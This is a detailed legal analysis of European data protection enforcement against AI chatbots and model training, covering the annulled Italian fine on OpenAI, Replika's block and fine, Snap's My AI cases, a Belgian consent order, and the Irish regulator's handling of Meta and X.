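OpenAI's worldwide turnover in 2023 was about $1.03 billion, or €948 million. The higher ceiling, 4% of turnover, was therefore about €38 million, and the total fine came to 1.58%. More than a third of the total was for OpenAI's failure to agree an information campaign with the Garante. That part was almost eighteen times the fine for the unreported data breach. The Garante rated the campaign failure as serious because the campaign was a condition for letting ChatGPT return to Italy. It rated the data breach as minor because few people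 were affected, the data were not sensitive and OpenAI had fixed the fault quickly.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an authority may fine a company only for an intentional or negligent breach. OpenAI argued that it had acted neither intentionally nor negligently, because it was a small research organisation that had never planned to run a major consumer service. The Garante replied that a company must comply before it processes people's data, whether or not the product succeeds. It considered it negligent in itself for OpenAI to wait for success before dealing with the GDPR, and called the negligence serious. It gave OpenAI credit for the changes the company had made since the ban.

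Christakis questioned whether the fine was proportionate, since it was not far below a €20 million penalty against Clearview AI, a company widely criticised for mass biometric surveillance. But Christakis thought the findings were hard to contest.

The Garante also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign on Italian radio, television, newspapers and the internet. OpenAI had to explain how ChatGPT works, how it had used the data of users and non-users for training, and how people could object or have their data erased. It had 60 days to submit a plan and had to begin within 45 days of the Garante's approval. According to Christakis, the Garante had never before used its power to order such a campaign. OpenAI could have settled the case by paying half the fine within 60 days, but it went to court.

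### The Rome judgment

OpenAI's appeal automatically suspended the campaign, and on 21 March 2025 the court suspended the fine while the case was pending, on condition that OpenAI provide a guarantee for the full amount.

OpenAI challenged the decision on ten grounds. It argued first that the Garante had lost competence, the legal authority to decide the case. As a fallback, it argued that if Ireland had competence only over ongoing breaches, OpenAI's alleged breaches were ongoing. It also disputed the date from which the GDPR applied, each of the five breaches, the size of the fine and the need for a campaign. A single judge accepted the first ground and annulled the whole decision without examining the other nine (Tribunale di Roma, 2026). Each side had to bear its own costs because the question was new. The full reasoning became public on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *How Europe's AI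 privacy rules are being gamed*.

The Garante and the court agreed about who was competent until 15 February 2024, and disagreed about everything after that.

| Date | Event | Competent on the Garante's theory | Competent on the court's theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT | Garante | Garante |
| 24 March 2023 | OpenAI forms its Irish company | Garante | Garante |
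| 26 January 2024 | Garante opens formal proceedings | Garante | Garante |
| 15 February 2024 | DPC recognises the Irish company as OpenAI's EU establishment | Garante for finished breaches, DPC for ongoing ones | DPC for everything not yet decided |
| 2 November 2024 | Garante adopts decision 755 | Garante for finished breaches, DPC for ongoing ones | DPC |

The court accepted that the Garante was competent for Italy until February 2024 because OpenAI had no lead authority. Registering a company in Dublin did not change that, because the GDPR defines an establishment as a real and lasting operation, and a new company may exist only on paper. The court also accepted that the Garante had lawfully opened proceedings in January 2024. But by the court's reasoning, the Garante should have sent the whole file to the Irish data protection authority twenty days later.

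### The argument over "mainly"

The GDPR has no rule for a company that sets up in the EU while an authority is already investigating it. The EDPB's *Opinion 8/2019 on the competence of a supervisory authority* (2019), requested by the French and Swedish authorities, comes closest to one. According to the opinion, the role of lead authority can pass to another authority until there is a final decision. When a company creates its first EU establishment during a case, "every pending proceeding" goes to the authority of the country where the establishment is. The first authority's earlier actions remain valid, and the new authority can use the evidence the first one gathered.

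The dispute was about a sentence on the opinion's scope, in which the EDPB wrote that the questions before it "mainly relate to infringements of a continuing or continuous nature". A continuing infringement is one act or omission that lasts, such as leaving a required notice off a website for a year. A continuous infringement is a series of similar acts, such as sending an unlawful email every week. The Garante concluded that the transfer rule covered only these two types, and that if a breach had ended before the establishment appeared, the authority competent at the time of the breach could still punish it.

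The court replied that "mainly" does not mean "only". It read the sentence to mean that the problem arises more often with long-lasting breaches, because they are more likely to overlap with a company's move. The same rule applies to a finished breach if it is the subject of a pending case.

The wording of the opinion as a whole favours the court's reading. Neither the phrase "every pending proceeding" nor the conclusion contains an exception for finished breaches. But according to the disputed sentence, infringements "need to have been committed over a certain period of time" for a change of establishment to intervene, which reads more like a condition than a statement about frequency. The EDPB's ChatGPT taskforce also seems to have understood the rule as the Garante did. Christakis points to a footnote in the taskforce's May 2024 report, according to which authorities should transfer pending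 proceedings to the lead authority where the infringements are continuing or continuous. The judgment does not discuss this footnote. The opinion is not binding, although the court treated it as authoritative guidance.

The court also had practical reasons. If competence depended on the type of breach, a judge would have to examine the breach before knowing whether the authority was allowed to rule on it, and several authorities might handle parts of the same case. The date of the final decision is much easier to establish than whether a breach has ended, which lawyers can dispute.

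Decision 755 shows how hard the categories can be to apply. The Garante dated the lack of age checks to a single day, 30 November 2022, and called the breach finished. But when assessing its seriousness, the Garante said the breach had lasted four months and ended only because of the emergency order. An omission that lasts four months is a continuing infringement under the EDPB's definition. The Garante could have avoided the difficulty by asking only whether each breach was still going on when OpenAI gained its Irish establishment. OpenAI had introduced age checks in Italy by then, so this breach would have remained with the Garante.

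The Garante also argued that a breach should be judged under the law in force when it occurred. The court answered that the law had not changed between 2022 and 2024, only where OpenAI was established. In support of its reading, the court noted that other authorities had handed their OpenAI files to Ireland after February 2024.

One of the court's supporting arguments is weak. It cited two rulings of the Court of Cassation, Italy's highest court, in which the Garante's power to impose penalties depended on a company or a stable organisation in Italy, and noted that OpenAI had neither. Taken literally, this argument would prevent the Garante from fining any foreign company without an Italian presence, even one with no establishment anywhere in the EU. That result is hard to reconcile with the court's view that the proceedings against OpenAI had begun lawfully.

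### Whether anyone can still act

The most serious criticism of the judgment comes from Christakis and the Italian data protection lawyer Giulio Monga, who argue in *Establish, Then Escape* (2026) that the court took the case away from Italy without showing that Ireland could take it. A lead authority's competence comes from the company's establishment in its country, and everything the Garante punished happened before OpenAI had an establishment in Ireland. If Ireland also lacks competence over that conduct, no authority can punish it, and the same applies to OpenAI's launch-period conduct in every other EU country.

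The GDPR's definition of cross-border processing, which the court quoted, gives this argument some support. It covers processing "in the context of the activities" of an establishment in the EU, and OpenAI had none during the launch period. The lead authority's special role applies only to cross-border processing, so that role arguably never extended to the launch.

Christakis and Monga illustrate the possible consequences with DeepSeek. About a dozen European authorities are investigating it separately because its maker has no EU establishment. If the company acquired one a month before the first fine, the Rome court's reasoning would invalidate that fine and end all the other pending cases. Christakis and Monga think the law is unsettled enough that the EU's Court of Justice should perhaps decide the question.

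There are good reasons to doubt that the gap is as complete as they fear. Under the EDPB's opinion, a transferred proceeding continues under the new lead authority, and it would make little sense to transfer a case that the new authority had no power to decide. The Garante could also still object to the DPC's draft decision. OpenAI argued in Rome that only the DPC was competent to rule on the alleged breaches, so it would be in an awkward position if it now denied the DPC's power over the launch period. If the DPC refused to take the case, it might return to the Garante, because the judgment lists a lead authority's refusal among the exceptional circumstances in which another authority can act.

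These points make it more likely that Ireland can act, but none of them settles the matter. It would also be strange for the DPC to have to decide whether to punish OpenAI for disobeying the Garante's order about an advertising campaign in Italy, or whether OpenAI broke the law by reporting a data breach to the DPC alone. The court did not discuss either problem.

PPC Land describes the judgment as a playbook for foreign companies to launch across Europe, wait for investigations and then establish themselves in the country whose regulator they prefer. Critics expect that country to be Ireland. According to the privacy group noyb, cited by PPC Land, only 0.6% of the fines imposed on major companies there have been collected, though billions are still under appeal.

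There is little evidence that OpenAI followed such a plan. It formed its Irish company six days before the emergency order, and it says it had been working on this before the data breach. Decision 755 mentions a privacy policy that OpenAI issued on 15 December 2023 to take effect on 15 February 2024, the date on which the Irish company took over European users. OpenAI had therefore probably fixed that date before the Garante charged it on 26 January, though it already knew it was under investigation.

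Another company could copy the sequence deliberately. As a safeguard, the EDPB requires the company to prove that a new establishment is genuine and lasting. This would stop a company that only rents a postbox in Dublin, but not one that times the opening of a real office to its advantage.

An authority can protect itself from losing competence over a case by deciding faster. OpenAI answered the Garante's last request for information in November 2023, and the Garante sent its formal charges two months later. By then it could hardly have heard OpenAI's defence and reached a decision before 15 February. If it had brought charges in the summer of 2023, it might have reached its decision before OpenAI had its Irish establishment, and the argument that it had lost competence would have failed.

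Under the judgment, the Garante could still use the urgency procedure in Article 66 to order a temporary stop in Italy, because the court named that procedure as one of the exceptions to the lead authority's competence. A national authority may therefore be able to suspend a chatbot without having the power to fine its maker afterwards.

### The other European investigations

Several European authorities started investigating ChatGPT in the spring of 2023. The Spanish authority and those of several German states opened cases. The Polish authority acted on a complaint by the security researcher Lukasz Olejnik about false biographical information, and the French authority received at least five complaints. On 13 April 2023, Ireland's DPC asked OpenAI about the data breach, and it received an answer two weeks later, although OpenAI had no establishment in Ireland yet.

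By March 2026 none of them had published a final decision on the launch period. Christakis recalls that shortly after the Italian fine, a representative of another EU authority said its decision on OpenAI was ready and would be published imminently, but it never was.

The one-stop-shop is the most likely explanation for much of this silence. The judgment does not name the authorities that passed their files to Ireland, so it is unclear which national cases ended this way and which are dormant. The DPC became responsible for OpenAI's ongoing processing throughout the EU, and the Garante sent it the questions about accuracy and legitimate interests. The Garante was the only authority to impose a penalty, which was later annulled.

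The EDPB's taskforce was supposed to coordinate these investigations, but its report gave only preliminary views because the national cases were still under way. The Garante cited the report when discussing accuracy, the charge it then left to Ireland. The report gave authorities a shared reading of the law, but it could not bind OpenAI or replace a decision.

### Amazon's fine and a possible appeal

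Within days of the Rome judgment, an administrative court in Luxembourg annulled the €746 million GDPR fine that the country's data protection authority had imposed on Amazon in 2021 over targeted advertising. The two annulments have little in common legally. The Luxembourg court largely upheld the finding that Amazon had broken the law. It annulled the fine because the authority had not properly assessed whether Amazon was at fault or the amount was proportionate, and it left the authority free to reconsider the case.

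Decision 755 would have been less vulnerable to that objection, because the Garante had argued at length that OpenAI was negligent. But a court confirmed the Luxembourg authority's finding that the company in that case had broken the law, while no court has confirmed or rejected the Garante's findings against OpenAI.

The Garante could appeal the judgment to the Court of Cassation. When it received the ruling in March 2026, it could not yet say whether it would, because the reasons had not been published. In June, PPC Land still described an appeal as possible. The Garante has removed decision 755 from its website and says the removal is temporary.

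An appeal would depend on whether the Garante had competence over the case. If the Court of Cassation found that it did, the courts would still have to rule on OpenAI's nine other grounds, including its argument that the GDPR did not yet apply on the day ChatGPT was launched. None of the ten grounds was that the Garante had missed a deadline for imposing penalties, so recent disputes in Italy about such deadlines do not explain the annulment.

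## Chatbot users' conversations: Replika, My AI and a Belgian order

The Italian case against OpenAI was largely about data the company had copied from the web. Regulators and courts have also acted over what people tell chatbots, which can include their illnesses, relationships and religious doubts. The Garante blocked the companion chatbot Replika in February 2023 and fined its maker, Luka, €5 million in 2025. Snap, the company behind the messaging app Snapchat, avoided a UK order against its chatbot My AI by rewriting a risk assessment. In September 2026 a German court barred Snap's London subsidiary from using My AI chats for advertising in the way it had been. Two months later, Belgium's data protection authority ruled that a chatbot app needed explicit consent to train on its users' sensitive conversations.

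### The block on Replika

Replika's users create a virtual companion and choose whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. Luka, a US company, promotes Replika as a way to improve mood and calm anxiety.

On 2 February 2023, two months before the ChatGPT ban, the Garante's president signed an emergency order that temporarily stopped Luka from processing the data of people in Italy. Anyone could register with a name, an email address and a gender. The chatbot could send sexually explicit replies to a child, and it did not cut off users who made clear they were minors. The Garante's *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the decision that imposed the fine, also mentions foreign press reports of self-harm linked to the chatbot.

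Luka replied that its mobile app had already had an age gate, that adult content was behind a paywall, and that it had given the app Apple's highest age rating, 17 and over. The Garante nevertheless found that there had been no age check on the day of the order.

Luka blocked access from Italy and twice asked the Garante to lift the order. On 22 June the Garante agreed to suspend it on six conditions. Luka had to:

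- show users in Italy an updated privacy policy before they registered;
- put an age gate on every registration page;
- add a cooling-off period, so that a child whom the gate had turned away could not immediately try another date of birth;
- give users an easy way to exercise their data protection rights;
- submit a plan for keeping out under-18s, possibly by analysing their language;
- submit a plan for letting users report inappropriate replies.

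On 14 July Luka wrote that it had done all this, but it still described the Italian reopening as yet to come. Replika was therefore offline in Italy for more than five months, compared with four weeks for ChatGPT. Luka probably had less reason to hurry than OpenAI, since it said Italians were a tiny share of its users.

The changes also went further than OpenAI's, because they restricted what the chatbot would talk about. Luka limited sexual conversations to people who had been active users on 1 February 2023, and promised to end them for people in Italy. Romantic conversations in Italy would require a paid subscription, and Luka counted the payment card as an extra age check.

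### The €5 million fine

The Garante sent Luka formal charges in February 2024. Luka did not answer them or ask for a hearing. In April 2025 the Garante found three breaches, all judged as of 2 February 2023.

- **Legal basis (Articles 5(1)(a) and 6).** Luka's privacy policy mentioned consent, the provision of the service and other legal authorisation in general terms, without linking any of them to a particular use of data. It gave no legal basis for developing the language model. Luka later produced an impact assessment that did, but the document had no date, so it could not prove that Luka had made the choice in time.
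- **Transparency (Articles 5(1)(a), 12 and 13).** The policy was only in English and did not explain how long Luka kept data. It told under-13s to stay away, but not that the service was for adults only.
- **Age checks (Articles 5(1)(c), 24 and 25(1)).** Luka had taken no measures to keep children out.

The Garante cited Article 5(1)(c), which limits companies to the data they need, because it reasoned that a service for adults does not need children's data. Luka was therefore collecting too much whenever a child used the service. The Garante dropped its charges about children's consent because Luka did not have to find a legal basis for serving people it claimed to exclude.

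Luka has appealed. Notes on the Garante's decision and press release say the court challenge is pending, and neither mentions a judgment. The published decision omits the calculation of the €5 million fine, so it is hard to judge whether the amount was severe for a company of Luka's size. Enforcement Tracker's *Luka Inc*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, ranks the fine 74th out of 3,051.

The Garante's competence could also matter in this appeal. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that it had an establishment in the Netherlands, where staff took part in decisions about its language models. That would have made the Dutch authority the lead authority. The Garante rejected the claim because Luka had neither named the Dutch company nor supplied any documents, and its terms of service described a Delaware company operating in San Francisco. If Luka could prove in court that it had a real Dutch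 operation, the Rome judgment on OpenAI would give it a strong argument for annulment, but it would need much better evidence than it gave the Garante.

### How well the age checks worked

By the time of the fine, the Garante had tested the measures that Luka described in 2023.

| Measure | Luka's description in July 2023 | The Garante's findings in April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Age gate | Admits only people who give a date of birth that makes them 18 or over | A child who had lied could later enter the real date in the profile and keep using the app |
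| Cooling-off period | Blocks a second attempt for 24 hours, using account details and a cookie | Failed in a private browsing window if the child gave a new email address, even one that did not exist |
| Language analysis | Asks users who identify themselves as minors to confirm their age | Reacted only to particular inputs, such as an unmistakable statement that the user was under 18 |
| Reporting button | Lets users flag inappropriate replies | Existed, but the Garante could not tell what effect a report had |

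The Garante gave Luka 30 days to fix the age check and the remaining faults in its privacy policy, and 60 days to report what it had done. Even with its loopholes closed, the age check would accept a false date of birth, as ChatGPT's did.

Stronger age checks intrude more on privacy. Language analysis might catch some children who lie about their age, but the company would have to examine everyone's conversations for signs of age. Checking identity documents is more reliable, but the company would have to collect sensitive paperwork from adults unless an outside company did the checking, as Yoti did for OpenAI. The Garante acknowledged that there was no common standard for dependable age checks, but did not accept this as a reason for having no check at all.

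### The inquiry into Replika's training

Luka told the Garante that it developed its model from users' reactions to replies, their ratings of conversations, and short snippets of chat that put the ratings in context. It removed names, addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers, then shuffled the snippets. It therefore argued that it did not use personal data for development, although it also claimed legitimate interests as its legal basis.

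The two positions are compatible, because removing identifiers from a chat is itself processing. But snippets without names may still be personal data if their details identify one person.

Luka's position on special category data was weaker. It said that it did not collect such data, because users shared them spontaneously, and that by sharing them users gave explicit consent. But a person who chooses to tell a chatbot about their depression has not necessarily agreed to anything else the company may do with that information. The Garante suspected a breach of Article 9 in February 2023 but left it out of its formal charges.

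The Garante left the validity of Luka's legal bases to a separate inquiry covering the system from development to use. *AI*, the press release that announced the fine on 19 May 2025, lists what the Garante asked Luka to explain: its risk assessments, the protection of data during training, the categories of data involved, and any anonymisation or pseudonymisation. The Garante lists no outcome alongside its other documents on Replika, so the inquiry is probably still open.

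### The UK case against My AI

Snap began considering a generative AI feature in January 2023. It launched My AI, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's technology, for paying subscribers on 27 February and opened it to all UK users on 19 April. Until then, about 35.5% of My AI's daily users in the UK were aged 13 to 17, according to the *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) by the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection authority.

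The ICO's case concerned the duty to assess risks in writing. Article 35 of the UK GDPR requires a company to assess the risks to people before it starts processing personal data in a way that is likely to be high-risk. If the assessment shows that the risk would stay high despite safeguards, Article 36 requires the company to consult the ICO before it starts.

Snap at first declined to hand over its assessment, calling it a "live document". The ICO then formally demanded it and received four versions, the earliest dated three days before the launch. On 6 October 2023 the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice, which sets out an order the regulator intends to make and invites the company to respond. The order would have stopped Snap from processing UK users' data for My AI until the ICO had approved a new assessment.

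The ICO provisionally concluded that Snap had not properly considered how generative AI changed its use of data, the risks of targeting teenagers with marketing, or the large-scale processing of special category data. It also provisionally concluded that Snap had not explained why it removed an in-app warning against sharing confidential and sensitive information with My AI.

All four versions also rated the remaining risk to teenagers as "high" and marked it as accepted, yet Snap had not consulted the ICO. Snap said its staff had agreed on "medium" before the launch, but someone had recorded the rating wrongly and nobody had noticed as the error was copied from one version to the next. The ICO remarked that Snap had made the same important mistake four times in a process it called rigorous. It still accepted the explanation, partly because of a signed witness statement from a senior executive.

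Snap submitted a fifth, much more detailed assessment on 22 November 2023. The ICO approved it and closed the case on 21 May 2024 without an order or a fine. Snap had also revised its privacy policy, its Family Centre and the notice users see before their first chat.

The threat of an order had therefore led Snap to produce a proper risk assessment almost nine months after the launch. The ICO did not rule on whether Snap's use of the conversations was lawful, but its decision describes how the advertising worked. Snap's software searched messages for keywords suggesting that a user might want to buy something. If it found any, Snap sent Microsoft the message, a user ID, whether the user was under 18 and other metadata, and Microsoft generated an advertisement to include in My AI's reply. Snap also used the keywords to select advertisements elsewhere in its service.

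### The Cologne ruling on advertising

On 24 October 2023, less than three weeks after the ICO's preliminary notice, the Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv) sent Snap a warning letter. The federation sued in March 2024, and the regional court in Cologne upheld its claim in full on 17 September 2026.

The judgment, the Landgericht Köln's *33 O 120/24* (2026), forbids Snap Group Limited, the London subsidiary that contracts with German users, to do three things:

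- process data from My AI chats for advertising without a legal basis, in the way that the chatbot's opening notice described;
- obtain consent to advertising through boxes it has already ticked;
- preselect alcohol and gambling as advertising topics in minors' accounts.

Each breach could cost up to €250,000. The ban on preselected topics is based on German youth protection and gambling law, not the GDPR. Snap denied ever allowing alcohol or gambling advertisements to reach minors, but the court considered the preselection unlawful either way.

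Before their first chat, users had to confirm a notice saying that My AI could use what they told it to improve Snap's products and personalise their experience, including advertisements. Snap argued that it had legitimate interests in using the data and that it did not process special category data. According to the Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *Snapchat darf KI-Chatdaten nicht einfach für Werbung nutzen* (2026), Snap also argued that users forced sensitive information on it unasked.

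The court rejected these arguments, in reasoning that the lawyer Carsten Föhlisch quotes at length in *LG Köln*. Article 9 takes priority over Article 6, so a company cannot fall back on legitimate interests for special category data, whether it asked for the data or the user volunteered them. Snap had in any case encouraged users to confide in My AI, whose introduction invited all sorts of questions. A page of Snap's privacy site advised against sharing sensitive information, but the court thought that most users would never see it and that advice is not a prohibition. The court added that children of 13 are less aware of the risks than adults.

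No data protection authority brought this case, but two influenced it. Germany's federal commissioner and the authority for North Rhine-Westphalia, Cologne's state, submitted written statements, and the court adopted reasoning from both (Rijo, 2026, *Snap faces up to 250,000 euros per breach over My AI chats*). Almost three years passed between the warning letter and the judgment, whereas the ICO had closed its narrower case within a year.

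The ruling is not final, and Snap plans to challenge it. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *AI training with sensitive data* discusses a more lenient view in connection with a ruling by Cologne's higher regional court, which sits above the court that ruled against Snap. On that view, if a company processes sensitive data unintentionally and without targeting them, Article 9's prohibition applies only once the person concerned makes a request. Snap could point out that its keyword search looked for signs of buying, not of illness or religion. But the product invites people to talk about anything, so it is hard to call the processing of sensitive data unintentional.

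### What the Belgian authority ordered

Belgium's data protection authority, the Autorité de protection des données (APD), dealt with training rather than advertising. On 17 November 2026, it published its decision on a complaint about an app that lets people build their own chatbots. Its announcement, *L’APD ordonnne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*, does not name the company.

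The authority distinguished ordinary conversations from those containing special category data. The company could train on ordinary conversations on the basis of legitimate interests. Improving the coherence and relevance of the chatbots' answers was a legitimate aim, the training was necessary for it, users could reasonably expect it, and the company had safeguards in place. To train on conversations containing special category data, the company needed the users' explicit consent, which it did not have.

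The Garante had not decided whether legitimate interests could justify training for either ChatGPT or Replika. In its own case, the Belgian authority found that the company could rely on legitimate interests to train on ordinary conversations.

The authority also found that the company had not told users enough about how it used their conversations. It issued a reprimand and gave the company four months to correct two remaining breaches, which were the training on sensitive conversations and the lack of information about it. After that, each uncorrected breach will cost the company €1,000 a day. The parties have 30 days to appeal.

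If the company corrected neither breach, it would owe €2,000 a day, or €730,000 over a full year, which is about 15% of Luka's €5 million fine. Luka's fine punished past conduct, so Luka owes it even if it has since fixed everything, unless a court annuls it. The Belgian penalty is meant to secure compliance, and the company will pay nothing if it complies on time. For a small developer, €730,000 a year is a strong reason to comply. A large one might find it cheaper to pay than to give up the data, but it would then risk a separate fine for disobeying an order.

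### Whether sensitive conversations can be separated

The Belgian distinction is less clear in practice because one conversation can include data from different legal categories. Someone who asks for a recipe may mention diabetes in the next line. The Autorité de protection des données counts data as sensitive if they allow someone to infer a person's health, sexual orientation or religion. A question about which cheeses are safe in pregnancy could therefore qualify, even if the user doesn't mention being pregnant.

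Companies can do some of this sorting. Luka told the Garante that it had filters to recognise language about self-harm, and Snap's system answers messages on certain topics with vetted information and self-help resources. A developer could train a similar filter to keep conversations about health or religion out of its training data. The filter would have to process the sensitive messages to find them, but that would be much less intrusive than training on them.

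A filter would also make mistakes. Suppose an app has a million conversations, 50,000 of which contain sensitive data, and its filter catches 95% of those. The remaining 2,500 would still end up in the training set. If the filter also wrongly flagged 5% of the ordinary conversations, the company would lose 47,500 that it was allowed to use.

Those 2,500 conversations could be a serious legal problem because of the EU Court of Justice's 2023 ruling against Meta. The court held that if a company collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them at collection, Article 9 prohibits processing the whole set, even if only one item is sensitive. The Cologne court relied on this ruling. On a strict reading, a company that cannot separate sensitive conversations from ordinary ones cannot use legitimate interests for any of them, so the Belgian authority's finding on ordinary conversations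 would help it little.

A regulator might well be more lenient with a company that filters carefully but still misses a few conversations. The EDPB's draft guidelines on web scraping allow some leeway for sensitive data that a developer collects incidentally despite real precautions. But the case for leniency is weaker for a chatbot's operator because, unlike a scraper, it can ask its users for consent on screen.

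A company that cannot separate the conversations is therefore safest training only on those of users who have explicitly agreed. It would have to ask for this agreement separately, explain that sensitive information may be included, and leave the box unticked. It would still need to filter out what users write about other people, and to identify users too young to consent without a parent, with an age gate that is harder to get round than Replika's.

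## Ireland and the training of AI on personal data: Meta, X and AI agents

Ireland's DPC has changed how several of the largest technology companies train AI on Europeans' data, mostly by negotiating with them. Meta paused a plan to train on public Facebook and Instagram posts in June 2024, then went ahead in May 2025 with clearer notices, an easier way to object and more filtering. X (formerly Twitter) agreed to delete a batch of its users' posts after the DPC took it to court in August 2024. On 4 December 2026 the DPC announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages accessed through AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user.

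The DPC is the lead authority for these companies because they have their European headquarters in Ireland. It also became the lead authority for OpenAI when the company moved its European operations to Dublin in February 2024. By the end of 2025 the DPC had opened inquiries into X and Google but had not issued a final decision on whether any company's training of a generative model was lawful.

### Bard's late arrival in Europe

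The DPC first held up a major chatbot in June 2023, when Google was about to launch Bard, its rival to ChatGPT, in the EU. The DPC said it had received neither a detailed briefing nor an impact assessment under Article 35 of the GDPR. Google postponed the launch by about a month, although the DPC had issued no order. By the time Bard launched on 13 July, Google had given users more information, changed their privacy controls and promised the DPC a report after three months of operation.

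### Meta's plan and the pause

In March 2024 Meta told the DPC that it intended to train its language model on public content that adults in the EU had shared on Facebook and Instagram. The content included posts, photos and captions, and users had until 26 June to opt out, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Ireland, Hamburg DPAs take action on Meta’s AI training model*. Meta relied on legitimate interests instead of asking for consent, and the privacy group noyb complained to data protection authorities about this choice.

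Meta paused the plan on 14 June, twelve days before the deadline. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) welcomed the decision in a three-sentence statement, *The DPC's Engagement with Meta on AI* (2024). It credited "intensive engagement" but did not explain what it had objected to. Meta called the pause a "step backwards for European innovation", Silicon Republic reported.

No order required Meta to stop, but it knew that the DPC could seek one, that noyb's complaints were pending and that the Hamburg authority supported the Irish position. A company in that situation may call its decision voluntary, but it is choosing a pause it can manage over a ban whose terms it would not control.

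The pause lasted more than eleven months. In September the DPC asked the EDPB for a formal opinion on AI models, which the board adopted that December as Opinion 28/2024. Meta then revised its plan and sent the DPC new documents in February 2025. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on Meta AI* (2025), published six days before training was due to start on 27 May, sets out what Meta had changed:

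- It notified all users in both 2024 and 2025, and gave them longer to react.
- It made the objection form easier to use, kept it open for over a year, and made it work inside the apps and in every European country.
- It told users how to switch all their published posts from public to private, which would keep them out of the training data.
- It improved its de-identification, its filtering of the datasets and its filters on the model's output.
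- It updated its risk assessments and its written case for relying on legitimate interests.

De-identification removes details such as names before training, and output filters are meant to stop the trained model from revealing personal details. These measures could protect people who never saw a notification, including people without an account who appear in someone else's public photo. The DPC did not publish any test of how well the measures work.

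Meta kept most of its original plan when it eventually began training. It still trained on adults' public posts, relied on legitimate interests, and used the posts of everyone who did not object. Ísland.is, the public information site of Iceland, where the GDPR also applies, told users that Meta would treat silence as approval and that they had until the end of May to object. The procedure did improve, because people had a better chance of finding out about the plan and objecting before training, when an objection is far more effective than it is afterwards. Christakis, writing for the Cross-Border Data Forum, thinks the conditions of the eventual training "bore little resemblance" to Meta's original proposal, which seems too generous.

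The Belgian, Dutch and Hamburg authorities warned users about Meta's plans in April 2025 (Euronews, 2025). Under the one-stop-shop, they could comment on the DPC's work and advise their own residents, but they could not easily stop Meta themselves.

### The attempt to stop Meta in Cologne

A German consumer organisation, the Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen, applied for an injunction to stop the training, but Cologne's higher regional court refused it on 23 May 2025. After the brief examination that urgent cases allow, the court held that Meta could rely on legitimate interests because it was using only posts that anyone could already find through a search engine, it had taken steps to reduce the intrusion, and users could object or make their posts private.

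Public posts also contain special category data. The court took a lenient view of this because Meta was not targeting such data. Snap might now invoke the same view in its own Cologne case.

The judges also noted that their assessment matched that of the DPC, which had not taken action against Meta and intended to monitor the training. In its *Annual Report 2025* (2026), however, the DPC wrote that it "has not approved or found compliant" Meta's use of personal data for training. Its statement of May 2025, published two days before the judgment, contained no such disclaimer. The court had therefore treated the DPC's decision not to intervene as a point in Meta's favour, although the DPC had never published a legal analysis that anyone could examine or appeal.

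The judgment decided only the application for an injunction, and a court could still disagree after a full trial. But the judgment led Hamburg's authority to drop, a few days later, an urgent measure it had been considering.

Meta's follow-up report has also been delayed. In May 2025 the DPC expected it that October. By the time of the annual report, Meta had to deliver it only after completing a training run with European data. There may be a good technical reason, since it is hard to evaluate safeguards for a model that does not exist yet. But the DPC will learn how well the safeguards worked only after Meta has used the data.

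### Brazil's order against the same practice

Meta also changed its privacy policy in Brazil to allow training on personal data, with effect from 26 June 2024. On 2 July Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, issued an order suspending that part of the policy and threatened a fine of 50,000 reais (about $9,000) for each day that Meta disobeyed. The ANPD said that Meta's legal basis looked inadequate, its information was unclear, users faced too many obstacles when they tried to object, and there were no proper safeguards for the data of children and teenagers.

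The fine can't have worried Meta, since a year of noncompliance would have cost it roughly $3 million. Openly defying a regulator in one of its largest markets would have been a much bigger problem. Meta complied, and in July it also switched off generative AI features it already offered in Brazil.

The ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August, after Meta submitted a compliance plan. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form to both users and non-users, and keep the data of under-18s out of training for the time being.

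Brazil and Ireland therefore ended up with similar terms. In both countries, Meta had to explain its plans better and make it easier to object, and it could then train on the posts of adults who did not object. The Brazilian suspension lasted two months, while Meta's European pause lasted almost a year, partly because the DPC waited for an opinion meant to align some thirty national authorities. The ANPD's approach also left a better public record of its objections to Meta's plan. The comparison suggests that a regulator can issue formal orders and still get quick results.

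### Taking X to the High Court

X did not agree when the DPC asked it to stop using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, a family of AI models made by Elon Musk's company xAI. It had been doing so since 7 May 2024. According to Kelly and O'Shea, X had switched this data sharing on for everyone by default and added an opt-out setting later. The consumer groups Euroconsumers and Altroconsumo complained to the DPC that X had not explained the purpose properly, was collecting more data than it needed and might be handling sensitive data without justification. X relied on legitimate interests as its legal basis, but the privacy policy it pointed to dated from September 2023, and the groups argued that it did not make clear how this basis applied to training AI.

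On 8 August the DPC went to the Irish High Court under section 134 of Ireland's Data Protection Act 2018, a power it had never used before. Section 134 lets the DPC ask the court to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when the DPC sees an urgent need to protect people's rights. The DPC asked for an order covering the training of any AI system that X used, and told the court that X had refused to stop the processing or delay the next version of Grok (The Irish Times, *High Court dispute between X and data regulator is resolved*, 2024). X denied breaking the law, called the proposed orders "draconian" and said they would prevent it from running essential parts of its platform in Europe.

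X agreed the same day to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August, according to the Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024). The judge, Ms Justice Reynolds, remarked that the matter was urgent because X had accepted that it needed safeguards but had introduced them months after the processing began, and not for all users at once. Her remarks, which the Data Protection Commission (2024) published when the case ended, are the closest any court came to assessing X's conduct.

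On 4 September X made its promise permanent, agreeing to delete the posts and not to process them. Its lawyer said X had already deleted them. The court struck out the case with the DPC's consent.

The DPC had asked for an order about all of X's AI training, but it accepted an undertaking that covered only the data X had processed during those three months. X could still train on other posts once it had better safeguards in place. As *The Irish Times* reported it, the undertaking also did not require X to do anything about a model it had already trained on the deleted posts. Some news reports wrongly said that X had agreed to stop using Europeans' data for Grok permanently. Newsday, for instance, reported that X would "permanently stop processing user data" for the chatbot.

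X's promise was stronger than Meta's commitments because X gave it to a court, so breaking it could amount to contempt. Meta had made its commitments to a regulator, which would have had to start a new procedure to enforce them.
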